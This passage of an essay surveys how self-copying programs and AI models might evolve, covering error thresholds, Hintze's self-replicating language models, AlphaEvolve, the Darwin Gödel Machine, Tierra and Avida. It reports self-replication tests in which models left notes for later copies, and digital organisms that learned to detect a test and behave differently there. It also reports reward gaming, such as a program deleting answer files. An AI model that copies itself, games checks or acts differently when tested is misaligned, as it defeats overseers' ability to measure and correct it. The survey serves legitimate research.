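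Even a model that managed all this would not yet be evolving. File transfers routinely check for errors, so a copied weights file normally matches the original bit for bit. A million devices running identical weights would be a very successful population in Butler's sense, but selection could not change its make-up because no member would have an inherited advantage. In von Neumann's scheme, variation arises when an accident alters the tape, and in the random soups, mutation and interaction constantly altered programs. When weights are copied exactly, variation must come from elsewhere. One possible source is notes that models leave for later copies. Nolan reports that small models did this in Anthropic's tests, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

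## How copies inherit and how they differ

Evolution needs copies that differ, but too many copying errors prevent it because they destroy useful traits before those traits can spread. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen, while studying how life might have begun, calculated how many errors a lineage can tolerate.

### The error threshold

Suppose a replicator is L symbols long, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u, independently of the others. A copy is exact only if every symbol comes out right, which has probability

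Q = (1 − u)^L.

If the best variant produces σ times as many copies as any competitor, but only a share Q of those copies still belong to the best variant, σQ must be greater than 1 for it to persist. The error rate at which this condition fails is called the error threshold. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) gives the example of a sequence of 100 symbols with a tenfold advantage, which persists until about 2.3% of symbols are copied wrongly. Above that rate, the population spreads almost evenly over all possible sequences.

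For small error rates, the condition is approximately L < ln σ / u, where L is the length, σ is the advantage and u is the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the maximum length that selection can maintain. Raising the advantage helps much less, since going from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the maximum length.

The same calculation can be applied to the tiny language models that the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze built in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). These models reproduce by reciting a program of 1,791 bytes. In the first generation, 14 of 20 recitations were exact, so Q is about 0.7. Solving (1 − u)^1791 = 0.7 gives an error rate u of about 0.0002 per byte, or one error in 5,000 bytes. The required advantage, 1/Q, is about 1.4.

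The figure of 1.4 is a rough estimate. The next two generations had 15 and 14 exact copies in 20, and all 60 copies together are compatible with a required advantage of about 1.2 to 1.7. This figure depends only on the share of exact copies, but the rate per byte and any extrapolation to longer programs also assume that errors are independent. At least some errors came in bursts, and one faulty copy had four wrong characters in a row. If errors were independent, a program ten times as long would be copied exactly only 3% of the time and would need a 35-fold advantage.

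Eigen's limit made the origin of life harder to explain. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the paradox that early molecules had to stay short because they had no enzymes to correct copying errors, but a short molecule cannot carry the instructions for making such enzymes. Computer files avoid this paradox because a file need not contain the code that checks it for errors. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1.2 gigabytes. If the model had to output its own weights with one error in every 5,000 bytes, each copy would contain about 240,000 errors.

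The required advantage of 1.4 means that each parent running Hintze's shortest program needs at least 1.4 offspring on average, or the lineage dies out. Every error in that program was lethal, so it had no inferior variants to compete with. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes the error threshold, where a less fit variant that tolerates errors better displaces the best one, from an extinction threshold, where even the best variant cannot replace itself. Only the extinction threshold applies when every error is lethal.

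A variation on their model shows how the two thresholds can fall at different error rates. Suppose one variant has three offspring and another has two, but errors spoil twice as large a share of the first variant's offspring. If errors spoil 40% and 20%, the first leaves an average of 1.8 good copies and the second 1.6. If they spoil 60% and 30%, the first leaves 1.2 and the second 1.4, so the less fertile variant wins. The population dies out only when errors spoil more than half of the second variant's offspring. Biologists call the success of variants that better withstand errors "survival of the flattest".

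Biologists have also disputed when an error threshold exists. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, argued that it disappears if some mutants are lethal. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof behind this claim arranged all variants in a chain, where each could mutate only into its neighbours. When they allowed any symbols to change, as in a real genome, a high share of lethal mutants could itself create a threshold. Bratus and colleagues add that the simple formula holds only when one variant is best and all others are equally bad. Real programs do not meet this condition, so 1/Q is a guide to the size of the problem, not an exact boundary.

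The error threshold does not depend on chemistry, however. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) finds it in a population of Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. The threshold is sharp only in an infinite population. A finite population eventually loses its best variant at any error rate, but the loss is expected to take several orders of magnitude longer once the rate drops below the threshold.

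### Language models that train their own offspring

Hintze compared five ways in which a language model could reproduce:

- It can copy its weights file exactly, which leaves no variation.
- It can recite a program that trains a new model from scratch.
- It can run a program that copies its weights and alters a few of them.
- It can teach a blank model from samples of its own output.
- It can copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a body of text that lineages inherit and vary.

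Other researchers had already shown exact copying. Hintze tested recitation, altered weights and teaching, and left the last method for others.

The reciting models follow von Neumann's scheme. A sealed test environment runs the recited text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it on the same text until it can recite it too. The environment picks each character at random according to the probabilities the model gives, so a model that is unsure of a character sometimes gets it wrong, and these errors are the mutations. To check that they were heritable, Hintze added filler text that the program ignored. One model changed a word in the filler, and all 20 of its offspring had the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

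Next, Hintze tested selection on a deliberately poor copier. Its program included 48 short lines that set the size of the new model, how fast it learned and how long it trained. An error in one of these lines changed a setting slightly without stopping the program. Only about 5.5% of the copier's offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 models then competed for 16 generations. Each model had the same computing budget, and whatever it did not use for its own training went into making offspring.

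The ancestor could produce 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 on average were exact copies, barely above the extinction threshold. In the first three generations after the ancestor, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Then two mutations spread through the population. One widened the model, the other made it learn faster, and both made its recitation more accurate. By generation 16, copy fidelity had reached 92%, and all 88 models that could still reproduce had both mutations.

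The result depended heavily on how Hintze measured success. In an earlier run, models that replicated faster were more likely to become parents, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Selection for accurate copying does not show that such models can adapt to anything else. Hintze therefore gave one lineage a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. A table of 64 letters in the program controlled the player. The program trained each new model to copy those letters less reliably, so that about four changed in each copy while most of the rest stayed the same. At every step Hintze continued from the best-scoring child that could itself reproduce. The lineage started at about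 the level of a random player and played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

This was adaptation, but it did not depend on the language model's intelligence, since the same search did about as well when an ordinary program mutated the table. Hintze also followed just one lineage and picked its survivor at each step, which is closer to breeding than to open competition.

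Parts of the program that did not affect selection drifted. Hintze selected one lineage for accurate copying that used few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. That lineage also carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title. Another lineage carried 100 facts, and after 300 steps it answered only 84 of the questions correctly. The game-playing lineage also lost some of its own parts. Hintze had selected it only for its score, and an early mutation that doubled the resources needed for copying stayed in the lineage. If AI models ever reproduced with errors like these, a safeguard that nobody tested for could degrade as the story did.

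### When weights are the genome

A model that copies its weights does not need to be trained in every generation. In Hintze's version, the weights produce a program that copies the weights, changes a few at random and plays the block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. None came close to perfect play. On average, the models that still worked handled 57 to 60% of the trials correctly, compared with 50% for their ancestor.

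Each model had 10,761 weights. At the highest mutation rate, one weight in 10,000, a copy had only about one altered weight on average, yet most populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. The network's output was itself a program, most of it code for copying, so it helped little that small changes to a neural network's weights usually change its output only slightly.

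Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided extinction because they stopped mutating. Nearly all their working models had disabled the line of code that altered the weights, so they made perfect copies of themselves. A model that never mutates leaves no broken offspring, so its descendants take over. When Hintze ran 80 further populations and gave zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, all 80 died out.

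### Teaching a real model's child

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a commercial model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was too small to write a self-copying program, so Hintze first trained it to recite one. The program sampled text from the model and used that text to train a child of the same design with random starting weights. At each word, the child learned the parent's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the sampled word alone.

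The child trained on about two billion tokens, which took two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a consumer graphics card. By then it had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. For example, if guessing scores 25% on a test and the parent scores 55%, such a child would score about 35%. It learned to recite the copying program well before it learned most of its parent's knowledge, and it retained more of the facts that its parent predicted with the most confidence. More training might help, but Hintze's data do not show whether the child would catch up or level off.

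Hintze measured only one generation and expects each further generation to lose more. If every generation kept a third of its parent's margin, a great-grandchild would have about 4% of the original. Making a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that capable models cannot evolve by teaching their offspring at present, because teaching takes too much computing time and loses too much of the parent's margin. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator on request had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one in the teaching experiment.

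Hintze is more worried about tiny models. They take little enough computation to rebuild in every generation, and somebody could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

Hintze expects selection for accurate copying to stop evolution in large models that copy their weights. That seems right when all variation comes from errors that the model can switch off, but less convincing when people or other programs supply the variation, as happens whenever someone fine-tunes a copied model. Hintze recognises this possibility and calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life.

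### Language models as the source of changes

Most of the mutations in Hintze's programs were harmful because nothing guided them. Turing had expected a human experimenter to think of better ones, and since 2023 several research groups have used language models for this. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved prompts, the written instructions that a model receives along with a question. Their system draws two prompts from a population, tests them on sample questions, and replaces the worse one with a changed copy of the better one. A language model makes the change:

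P′ = LLM(M + P),

where P is the old prompt and M is an instruction for altering it. The instruction M evolves as well, through M′ = LLM(H + M), where H is an instruction for altering instructions. In September 2023 Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2% for a rival method that used a fixed instruction for changing prompts. Its best prompt was a single word, which a human engineer would probably not have tried.

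Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) evolves programs. It keeps a database of candidate programs, gives some of the better ones to language models that propose changes, and scores the results automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the scoring program as the "fitness function". In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method dating from 1969. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods through 15 mutations, whereas 15 random changes would almost certainly have broken the program.

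AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. Gemini models supply AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the programs it evolves help to train the models that supply later mutations. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system in designing the company's next AI chips.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents changed their own code, whereas the language model in AlphaEvolve changes other programs. Each agent consisted of code around a language model whose weights stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examined records of its earlier test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The system discarded copies that could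 no longer edit code and kept the rest, including mediocre ones.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" (May 2025) reported that the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, up from 20.0% for the first agent. Its improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have lost this lineage. Progress also tapered off sooner when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that better agents made better changes. Humans kept control of the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

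*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that go further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole branch of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that some systems can get better at improving themselves in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

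The best score of a run is also a poor measure of how well a language model chooses its changes. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every change in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of change adjusted a number already in the program. Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before.

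For the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned the numbers in them with a standard optimisation method. Within 24 trials, 13 of the 15 programs matched or beat the final result of the whole run. Much of the later evolution on these tasks was therefore an inefficient way to adjust numbers.

For each of 36 breakthroughs, the researchers also asked language models to make the same change ten more times. The models almost never wrote the same program twice, so the exact program was largely a matter of luck. Much of its quality was repeatable, though, since the new program typically reached 76% of the original's score. These repeated trials bear on Simonton's measure of how "sighted" an idea is, which depends partly on the probability that someone tries the idea straight away. Researchers can put a model back in the same situation ten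 times, which they can't do with a human engineer.

### What an AI system can inherit

A copy of an AI system can inherit several things, and each has its own way of changing.

| What the copy inherits | What it is | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | What a model learned in its main training | A developer trains a new version |
| Fine-tune | The same weights after further training | New data or a new training goal |
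| Adapter | A small file of extra weights for an unchanged base model | Training of the adapter alone |
| Merge | Weights calculated from two or more models, for example by averaging | Other parents or proportions |
| Prompt | Written instructions | People or models reword it |
| Memory | Notes and records from earlier work | The agent adds, shortens or deletes entries |
| Tools and workflow | Programs an agent can run, and how it uses them | People or agents edit the code |
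| Training text from a parent | Samples of another model's output | Sampling errors and choice of samples |

Hintze cites experiments that have already built evolutionary systems by merging and mutating the weights of whole populations of models, using fine-tuning as the mutation, or evolving adapters on a fixed base model. Merged models are unusual among machines because they have two or more parents, as in sexual reproduction, so they can combine improvements from separate lineages, which simple copying cannot do.

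In most of these routes, a copy can also inherit what its parent acquired. A blacksmith's children do not inherit strong arms, because exercise changes muscles but not the genes in eggs and sperm. Von Neumann's machine similarly separates body from tape. An ordinary AI model has no separate tape. Training changes its weights, so copying the weights also copies what the training added. Hintze's reciting models are an exception, because each generation rebuilds its weights from text and loses anything its parent learned that was not in the text.

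Copies do not automatically inherit what a model learns after deployment. A deployed model's weights usually do not change as it answers questions, so whatever it works out in a conversation is lost unless someone saves it in a memory file or uses it for training. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, a simple form of inherited memory. An agent that starts from such notes can learn from an earlier agent's mistakes even though both have identical weights.

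Fine-tuning can also destroy some of what a copy would otherwise inherit. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explain that training on a new task adjusts the whole network towards that task and does nothing to preserve its older abilities. Developers can protect those abilities by mixing in old examples, but they have to store and reuse more and more data as the model keeps learning. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one purpose may therefore weaken another trait without noticing, and every copy made from that model will inherit the loss.

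Finally, the parts of one agent can have different ancestors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the code that their agents had evolved around one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used it with two others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of the test problems and the original code 19.0%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 33.0% and 23.0%. Useful tools can therefore spread from model to model, much as bacteria of different species exchange genes for drug resistance. An agent might have weights from one company, an adapter from a second and tools that descend from an agent built on a third company's model. Anyone measuring its fitness has to decide which of these lineages to count.

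## What selection produced in closed digital worlds

Lineages are easier to count in a closed digital world, where a researcher sets the rules, puts self-copying things into a computer's memory and can record every birth and mutation. People have built such worlds since 1953. What evolved in each world, and where evolution stopped, depended heavily on what the designer let the organisms do to one another.

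### Barricelli's numbers

Nils Aall Barricelli, a theoretical biologist, ran the first of these experiments on John von Neumann's computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The machine had about five kilobytes of memory, so Barricelli's world was a row of 512 squares, each either empty or holding a whole number.

In the simplest version, each number copies itself into the next generation, shifted by its own value. A 3 goes three squares to the right and a −2 goes two squares to the left. If two numbers land on the same square, the rule adds them and subtracts the square's previous value, so a 5 and a −2 landing where there was a 1 produce a 2. These collisions are the mutations, and the scarce resource is space. Some numbers survive better than others under such rules, and in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, Barricelli (1962) accepted that this was Darwinian evolution,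 but pointed out that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

Barricelli thought symbiosis was missing, so he added a rule that made numbers depend on one another. Suppose a 3 in square 10 puts its copy in square 13. If square 13 held a 5 in the previous generation, the 3 also puts a second copy five squares from where it started, in square 15. A number on its own therefore only moves, and it can multiply only when other numbers are present. *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, the 2026 English translation of his first paper on the subject, from 1954, describes these as rules that make symbiosis necessary. Numbers soon formed groups that reproduced as units. A group can vary in far more ways than its members can, since 20 elements with two possible states each can form 2^20 varieties, or about a million.

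*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) repeats some of these experiments and reviews Barricelli's findings. Groups exchanged numbers much as sexual organisms exchange genes, and damaged groups repaired themselves. Parasites appeared that could multiply only beside a host, and the host sometimes died. Later, when groups competed for the same place, Barricelli had them play a board game, TacTix, using strategies encoded in their numbers. The winner reproduced, and play improved over the generations. However, when a single collision rule governed the whole world, groups formed but evolution stopped producing new things. Change lasted longer when different patches had different rules.

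Barricelli's claim that mutation and selection are not enough without symbiosis seems too general. A plain number has no room to become more complex, but a program can grow longer. Barricelli answered that nobody may start with a complicated organism, because its complexity is what the theory has to explain. That is a fair demand on a theory of life's origin, but it matters less for machines, where people write the first organisms.

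### Darwin and Core War

In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, invented a game between self-copying programs. He and two colleagues, Douglas McIlroy and Robert Morris, described it ten years later in a letter, which Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* reproduces. Each player's programs formed a species, and all the species shared an arena of about 10,000 memory locations. The programs were written to copy themselves into free space and destroy members of other species. A program could protect up to 20 of its own locations, and it took control of the processor from any rival that probed one of them.

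After each round of the game, the players studied one another's programs and rewrote their own, so variation came from design, as it did with Turing's experimenter, and not from random mutation. McIlroy wrote a program of only 15 memory locations that could find and destroy others, and it won a few rounds while its rivals were still bad at searching. Then Morris wrote one of 44 locations that nobody could beat, and play ended a couple of weeks after it began.

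Morris's program attacked each rival at a certain distance from the rival's edge. If the attack worked, the program used the same distance on the next rival, and if the attack hit a protected location, the program changed the distance. Its offspring started with a distance that had already worked. So one number varied during play and passed from parent to offspring, as an acquired trait of the kind Lamarck had in mind.

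A. K. Dewdney introduced an updated version, Core War, in Scientific American in May 1984. Two programs in a simple language called Redcode share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches an instruction it cannot execute. Many Core War programs copy themselves, since several copies are harder to destroy than one, but they don't evolve unless somebody rewrites them. Random changes to this sort of code nearly always break it.

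Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, got round that difficulty by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes. Their system keeps an archive of programs that behave differently, asks the model to modify one of them, and keeps the result if it beats the archive's best program of the same general type. In a first experiment, they evolved a program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but the average program did so against only 27.9%, so most had specialised in the one opponent they had faced. The model's prior knowledge alone does not explain these results, because a program it wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average.

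In a second experiment, the winner of each round joined the list of opponents, so each new program also had to face earlier winners. Over 96 runs, later winners did better against human-written programs they had never faced. Winners from separate runs also grew more alike in behavior, although their code remained just as different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The trend is weak and shows up only across many runs.

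Some triplets of winners formed cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. These cycles were common when each new program faced only the latest winner, and fell by 77% when it faced up to ten earlier winners. An arms race can thus cycle in this way when there is no record of old opponents, as is the case in most populations, digital or living.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that could survive random mutation. In 1991 he presented Tierra, a virtual computer with a language designed for this. The language has 32 five-bit instructions, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. Programs find places in memory by matching short patterns instead of using exact addresses, so code can move without breaking every reference to it. Ray also chose a virtual computer for safety, because programs that evolved in real machine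 code might be hard to eradicate.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray started each run with a single ancestor program of 80 instructions in a memory that holds about 60,000. The ancestor finds the patterns that mark its two ends, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. It does nothing else, and Ray had written it for debugging. Programs compete for processor time and memory. When memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, mostly old ones and those that cause many errors.

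Mutations come from bits that flip at random anywhere in memory, from instructions that occasionally give a slightly wrong result, and from copying, which flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. By the formula for copy fidelity, copying errors alone leave about 92 to 97% of the ancestor's offspring as exact copies, so the ancestor can persist with an advantage of less than 10%. When Ray tried higher rates, the population often died out if at least half of the individuals mutated in every generation, and it adapted fastest if one in four did.

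Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One arose from a single flipped bit in instruction 42, which is part of the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine. The flip turned that pattern into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring contained only those 45, without the copying routine. Such offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs read and run one another's code and only stops them from overwriting it. When the short program calls for a copying routine, the search finds a neighbour's, and the program runs that. The short program is also quicker to copy.

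When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copying routine and died, and the hosts then recovered. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their resistance in a way Ray did not identify. Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, made parasites copy them. When a parasite ran such a host's copying routine, the host's code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's, so the parasite then produced copies of the host. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their successors became shorter by relying on similar neighbours to pass the processor back to them, until programs of 27 instructions settled between them and intercepted it. All this took about a billion executed instructions.

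The parasites also kept the community more varied. Ray put 20 sizes of host into a world without mutation, and after 30 million instructions eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

### Avida and the function EQU

Avida, a later system, gives each program its own region of memory and rewards programs for useful work. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to study how random mutation and selection could produce something that needs many parts working together, a difficulty Darwin had recognised.

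Each population filled a grid with room for 3,600 programs. A newborn program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so programs competed for space as well as processor time. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and the rest did nothing. Copying mistakes gave each of its offspring an average of 0.225 mutations.

A program could earn extra processor time by reading in strings of 32 bits and performing any of nine logic functions on them. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs' language has only one logic instruction, "nand", which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU needs at least five nands, coordinated by other instructions. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so a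 program that performed all nine functions got 2^25 (about 34 million) times as much time.

| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones (36 versions) | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where none of the simpler functions was rewarded. Those populations tried about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million where all functions were rewarded, so they had, if anything, more chances to find it. With no successes in 50 populations, the true rate at which EQU evolves under those conditions is unlikely to be above about 7%.

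Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace one winning lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step and required 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The mutation just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. EQU depended on that harmful mutation and disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the steps on the way to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because a complex feature has to evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. I think this answers people who doubt that selection can build complex things. However, the result also depends on a series of rewards that people designed.

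### Meeting the criterion and missing the purpose

Designing rewards is difficult, because selection favours whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can go wrong. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because a long fall gave them a high average speed.

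GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores a program by the number of tests it passes. Given a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One variant deleted those files, which caused the scoring routine to give every variant a perfect score.

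Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and for this he had to stop them from getting better at replicating. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, moved the mutant into a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. It deleted every mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

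The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. These organisms looked dead in the test but replicated faster than their ancestors in the main population. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would otherwise out-replicate its ancestors.

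Ofria's filter removed fast replicators that showed their speed in the test and left those that didn't. The organisms had no concept of a test and no intention to deceive. The same could happen wherever someone repeatedly tests a varying population, discards the failures and lets the rest reproduce, if the test differs from normal conditions in a way its members can detect. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often this happens.

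### Do parasites always appear?

Parasites arose in Barricelli's world and in Tierra, although neither designer had written any. In Tierra, they depended on Ray's decision to let programs run one another's code. Unsupervised copying alone was not enough to produce parasites in Avida. Each program there had its own memory, so one that lost its copying routine could not borrow a neighbour's.

A more defensible claim is that parasites are likely to evolve where one replicator can use another's means of copying, and where a replicator without its own takes fewer resources to copy. Even then, parasites may not last, as the hyper-parasites showed. The evidence also comes from only two worlds, and in both, one or two mutations could turn an ordinary replicator into a parasite.

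### Open-ended evolution

Artificial life researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of adaptation indefinitely. Ray thought Tierra qualified. He argued that an organism's environment consists largely of other organisms, so every new type creates opportunities and dangers for the rest, and complexity can lead to more complexity. The sequence of parasites, resistant hosts and cheats looks like the start of such a process.

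Ray's longer runs are less encouraging. When Tierra favoured small programs, the programs in each run shrank to a certain size and stayed there. In the best run they reached 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In other runs they stopped at 27 or 30 instructions. In runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, sizes stayed in the eighties for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. The mix of programs kept changing after that, but Ray saw no further jump. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions with no sign of stopping.

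But length is a poor measure of complexity. Lehman and colleagues report that programs evolved for practical tasks used to accumulate code that did nothing. Such code protects a lineage by making a random change more likely to hit something unimportant. They also report that when researchers let organisms evolve their own mutation rate, the rate fell to zero. The same happened in twelve of Hintze's populations.

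Avida's rules set a limit by rewarding only nine functions, so a program that performs all nine has no further function to earn from. The control that rewarded EQU alone shows how much the growth of complexity depended on rewards for simpler functions. In the Core War experiments, programs changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues had partly expected this, since each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing list. The Core War world was also not entirely closed, because the language model that wrote the changes had been trained on a great deal of human text.

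These worlds levelled off, or at least slowed, for different reasons, and the Evoloop also soon stopped producing new forms. These few well-known systems are not a survey, but none of them supports the conclusion that copying, variation and selection alone lead to unlimited growth in complexity.

They do not refute it either, because the runs were short. In Tierra, one generation of the whole population takes about 300,000 executed instructions, so Ray's longest run in the neutral setting, at 2.86 billion instructions, lasted very roughly 9,000 generations. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through that many generations in about four months. The worlds were also small and uniform, and Barricelli had already found that a more varied world keeps changing for longer. Ray later proposed a much larger reserve for Tierra, spread over a network of computers.

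### Instances or simulations?

Biologists have often dismissed such experiments as only simulations. Ray wrote that he meant "to synthesize rather than simulate life", and Lehman and colleagues regard digital evolution as real evolution in another medium. Barricelli was more careful and said his numerical organisms were not living.

In Tierra, the programs themselves reproduce and meet Lewontin's conditions, so Tierra is an instance of evolution and would be one even if it resembled nothing in nature. Whether the programs are alive is a separate question. By contrast, a program that calculates how the beaks of imaginary finches change over time is a simulation, because no finch reproduces. Sims's falling creatures are a mixed case, because the computer simulated their fall but actually copied and selected the descriptions of their bodies.

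The critics have a stronger case when they question whether results from one system apply to another. Avida had no Tierra-style parasites because of how it divides up memory, and the figure of 23 populations out of 50 comes from one table of rewards. Applying such results to AI systems would require showing that the relevant conditions are the same, such as who can use whose means of copying, which intermediate steps are rewarded, and whether members of the population can tell a test from ordinary use.

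## How to calculate selection when machines design their successors

The average of a trait in a population can change in two ways. Members with more of the trait may leave more copies than others, or the copies may differ from their parents. In Tierra and Avida, copies differed because of random errors. A machine that designs its successor could make much larger changes in one generation and choose their direction, so any calculation of its evolution has to separate the two kinds of change. The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that does this.

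### The Price equation

Price had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and a computer developer at IBM before he took up evolutionary theory in London. His equation compares two populations, usually parents and their offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it roughly as follows.

Each type of parent has a share q of the population and a trait value z. Let q′ be the share of the next generation that descends from that type. The type's relative fitness is w = q′/q, so a type that grows from 50% to 60% of the population has w = 1.2. Relative fitness always averages 1, because shares always add up to 1. Let Δz be the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. The mean of the trait then changes by

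Σ q′(z + Δz) − Σ q z.

Replacing q′ with qw and separating the terms gives

(Σ q w z − Σ q z) + Σ q w Δz.

Because w averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of w and z, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. So

change in the mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz),

where E stands for the average over parents. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(w Δz) is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and parents, in which parents with more offspring count for more.

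The equation follows from definitions alone, so it predicts nothing without values for w and Δz. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

For AI the equation is useful because it shows where an improvement came from. Suppose a company replaces every copy of a model with a version that scores five points higher on some test. No copy has out-reproduced another, so the selection term is zero and the whole gain is in the transmission term. Biologists more often see transmission work against selection. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* describes a balance in which selection improves a trait and transmission degrades it. Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022), in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of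 adaptive evolution*, argue that transmission can also produce adaptation on its own, when parents pass on useful responses they acquired. They cite male mice that learned to fear an odour through mild electric shocks. Two generations of their descendants startled at the odour though they had never been shocked. Passing on learned responses in this way is unusual in animals but routine when fine-tuned models are copied.

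### Fisher's theorem and a design that deceives

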